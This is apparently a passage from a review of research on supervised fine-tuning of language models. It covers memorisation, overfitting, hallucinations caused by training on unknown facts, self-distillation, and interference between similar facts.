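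The measure also identified fragile answers. The researchers gave models their training questions again but started the solution with "First" or "We know that", openings the original solutions didn't use. Accuracy, which had been almost perfect, fell sharply, most of all on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. A model that can only recite the solution to such a problem can't solve it another way when the opening words change.

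These results suggest that copying need not damage what a model learned beforehand. Test accuracy mostly stayed close to the value predicted from pre-memorisation accuracy. Because that measure keeps the best earlier score, test accuracy would have dropped well below the prediction if later copying had destroyed the ability to solve new problems. However, most of the runs lasted six epochs or fewer, so they don't show what happens after 128 epochs.

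### Brief denoising followed by overfitting

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion by breaking down the score a model gives to its next tokens into "interactions" between words of the prompt. To find these interactions, they hide different combinations of words and record how the score changes. In one example, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" add 0.41 to the score for "acceleration", but only when all three are present.

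Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions between words during LoRA fine-tuning on emotion labels, legal data and general instructions, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In roughly the first thousand updates, the models lost many interactions that involved a lot of words and whose positive and negative effects cancelled out, which the researchers call denoising. Later training added many new interactions of the same kind, and the gap between training and test loss grew along with them. The interactions that lasted throughout training were mostly simple and contributed most to the models' predictions. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning is useful only for a short time and that collecting large fine-tuning sets may be of limited value.

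The study is good evidence that early and late training change a model differently, but weaker evidence that late training makes answers worse. It measured loss, and in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments held-out loss rose while accuracy improved. Zhang and colleagues also count an interaction as generalisable only if a second model with a different architecture has it, so a useful pattern that only one model had learned would count as noise. The datasets also differ, because a label for an emotion doesn't contain thousands of tokens of reasoning that a model could learn to use elsewhere.

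### New facts and errors about old ones

The clearest evidence of harm comes from training on facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2, a Google base model, many questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and counted the fact as unknown to the model if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

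The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. At the best stopping point, after five to ten epochs, it had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, it had fitted everything and the unknown examples had become harmful. A simple equation predicted accuracy on the test questions, in per cent:

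accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted / all examples)

If half the training examples are unknown to the model, fitting all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. With such a training set, accuracy did fall from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

The damage was much greater when every training example was a fact the model didn't know. On questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. When the model trained only on facts it knew well, accuracy on those questions fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. The number of epochs alone therefore can't explain the errors.

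Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to guess, because every unknown example rewards it for stating something it has no basis for. Consistent with this, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the decline. With that change, accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% both at the best stopping point and after 50 epochs, though by the end it answered only 55.6% of all the questions.

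### Self-distillation and the cause of the errors

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose a different cause: new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models already knew before fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts fitted 99.9% of them and still answered 95.8% of the held-out questions correctly.

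Their remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy as a "teacher". Training then continues on both known and unknown facts with an extra term in the loss:

loss = training loss + λ × KL(teacher's predictions, current predictions)

The second term, weighted by λ, is the KL divergence at each token. It penalises the model for changing its predictions more than necessary. With this term, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the term (the difference was under 1.5 points).

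This makes a lack of storage space an unlikely cause. If the model had to discard old facts to make room for new ones, changing the loss function wouldn't have let it keep both. The total movement of the weights doesn't explain the errors well either. In a related test, penalizing this movement left about as much damage as ordinary training, unless the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning the new facts.

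To separate interference from guessing, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned all the facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with a million identifiers it fell by no more than 4. Partly scrambled names caused intermediate damage, in the same order as their similarity to real cities inside the base model:

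| Invented names (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens scrambled | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token scrambled | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The researchers explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. The size of the push is proportional to how similarly the network represents the two places. Ren and Sutherland's formula for a single training step has the same structure. This kind of interference may also be why Ghosh and colleagues' models gave answers taken from related examples.

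Guessing remains a possible explanation for these errors. A model could learn to guess when a question contains an ordinary-looking name but not when it contains a strange identifier. Self-distillation would also suppress guessing, because it resists any change in the model's answers. But guessing doesn't obviously predict the steady increase in damage as names become more city-like, so interference is the better-supported explanation.

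The problem is smaller with ordinary instruction data. Fine-tuning the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered its accuracy on held-out facts by only 2.6 points, though this left it 7.4 points below the highest level any run reached. With self-distillation, accuracy rose 3.1 points from where it started, and the model followed instructions slightly better than after standard SFT. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also preserved old facts, but in the earlier experiment a model trained this way learned almost none of the new facts.

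### Damage that appears only in later training

A test at the end of supervised fine-tuning can miss harm caused by repetition. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 base model on the model's own correct maths solutions. One adapter was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. A third was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different correct solution each time. After this training, all three models solved about 95% of new problems.

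Sheikh next trained each adapter for one epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to maths. Accuracy fell to 86.0% for the model trained on repeated solutions, while the other two stayed at about 95%. The third model had seen the same few problems just as often, so the weakness came from repeating the same text. In a harsher test with a higher learning rate, the first model's accuracy fell to 59.3% and the others again lost nothing. The first model also lost accuracy in further runs, but the size of the loss varied almost fivefold.

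The ability was still there, since five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap after the harsher test, and so did twenty updates on reasoning examples with almost no maths. Merging the first adapter into the model's weights and training a new one also protected the ability from the milder test. Sheikh always used LoRA for the reasoning training, so the result may not apply to models that learned to reason through full fine-tuning.

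### Content, skill and outcome

Differences in what the training examples contain explain much of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues' models could fit known facts almost perfectly without harm, but fitting unknown facts led to errors about other facts. Training on a long reasoning trace is more like fitting known facts if the base model can already carry out most of the steps. The model then has little new information to store, and repetition may mainly teach it to use those steps reliably and to stop when it has an answer. This would explain why repetition helped on AIME and GPQA, but nobody has tested it by varying the share of unfamiliar steps in the traces.

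One of Sheikh's experiments suggests that repetition is less useful for learning a new skill. The base model solved only 0.2% of problems that required multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. After training on worked solutions, the model that repeated a small set solved 37.9% of new problems, compared with 66.3% for the model that trained once on a larger set. This is the opposite of Kopiczko and colleagues' result, but it comes from a single artificial task and a different model.

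The amount of data has a similar effect on factual questions. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models did best after fine-tuning on only 240 examples, and that larger sets often made them significantly worse. With 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the model already knew the facts in them. Kopiczko and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning examples helped when a strong model had written them and training ran for enough epochs.

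The same training run can also look harmful or harmless depending on what is measured. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on narrow tasks such as customer support. Held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, while scores on the trained task held steady. In about half the cases, models became worse at following precise instructions on other tasks. In the support task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.78 on such instructions before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight.
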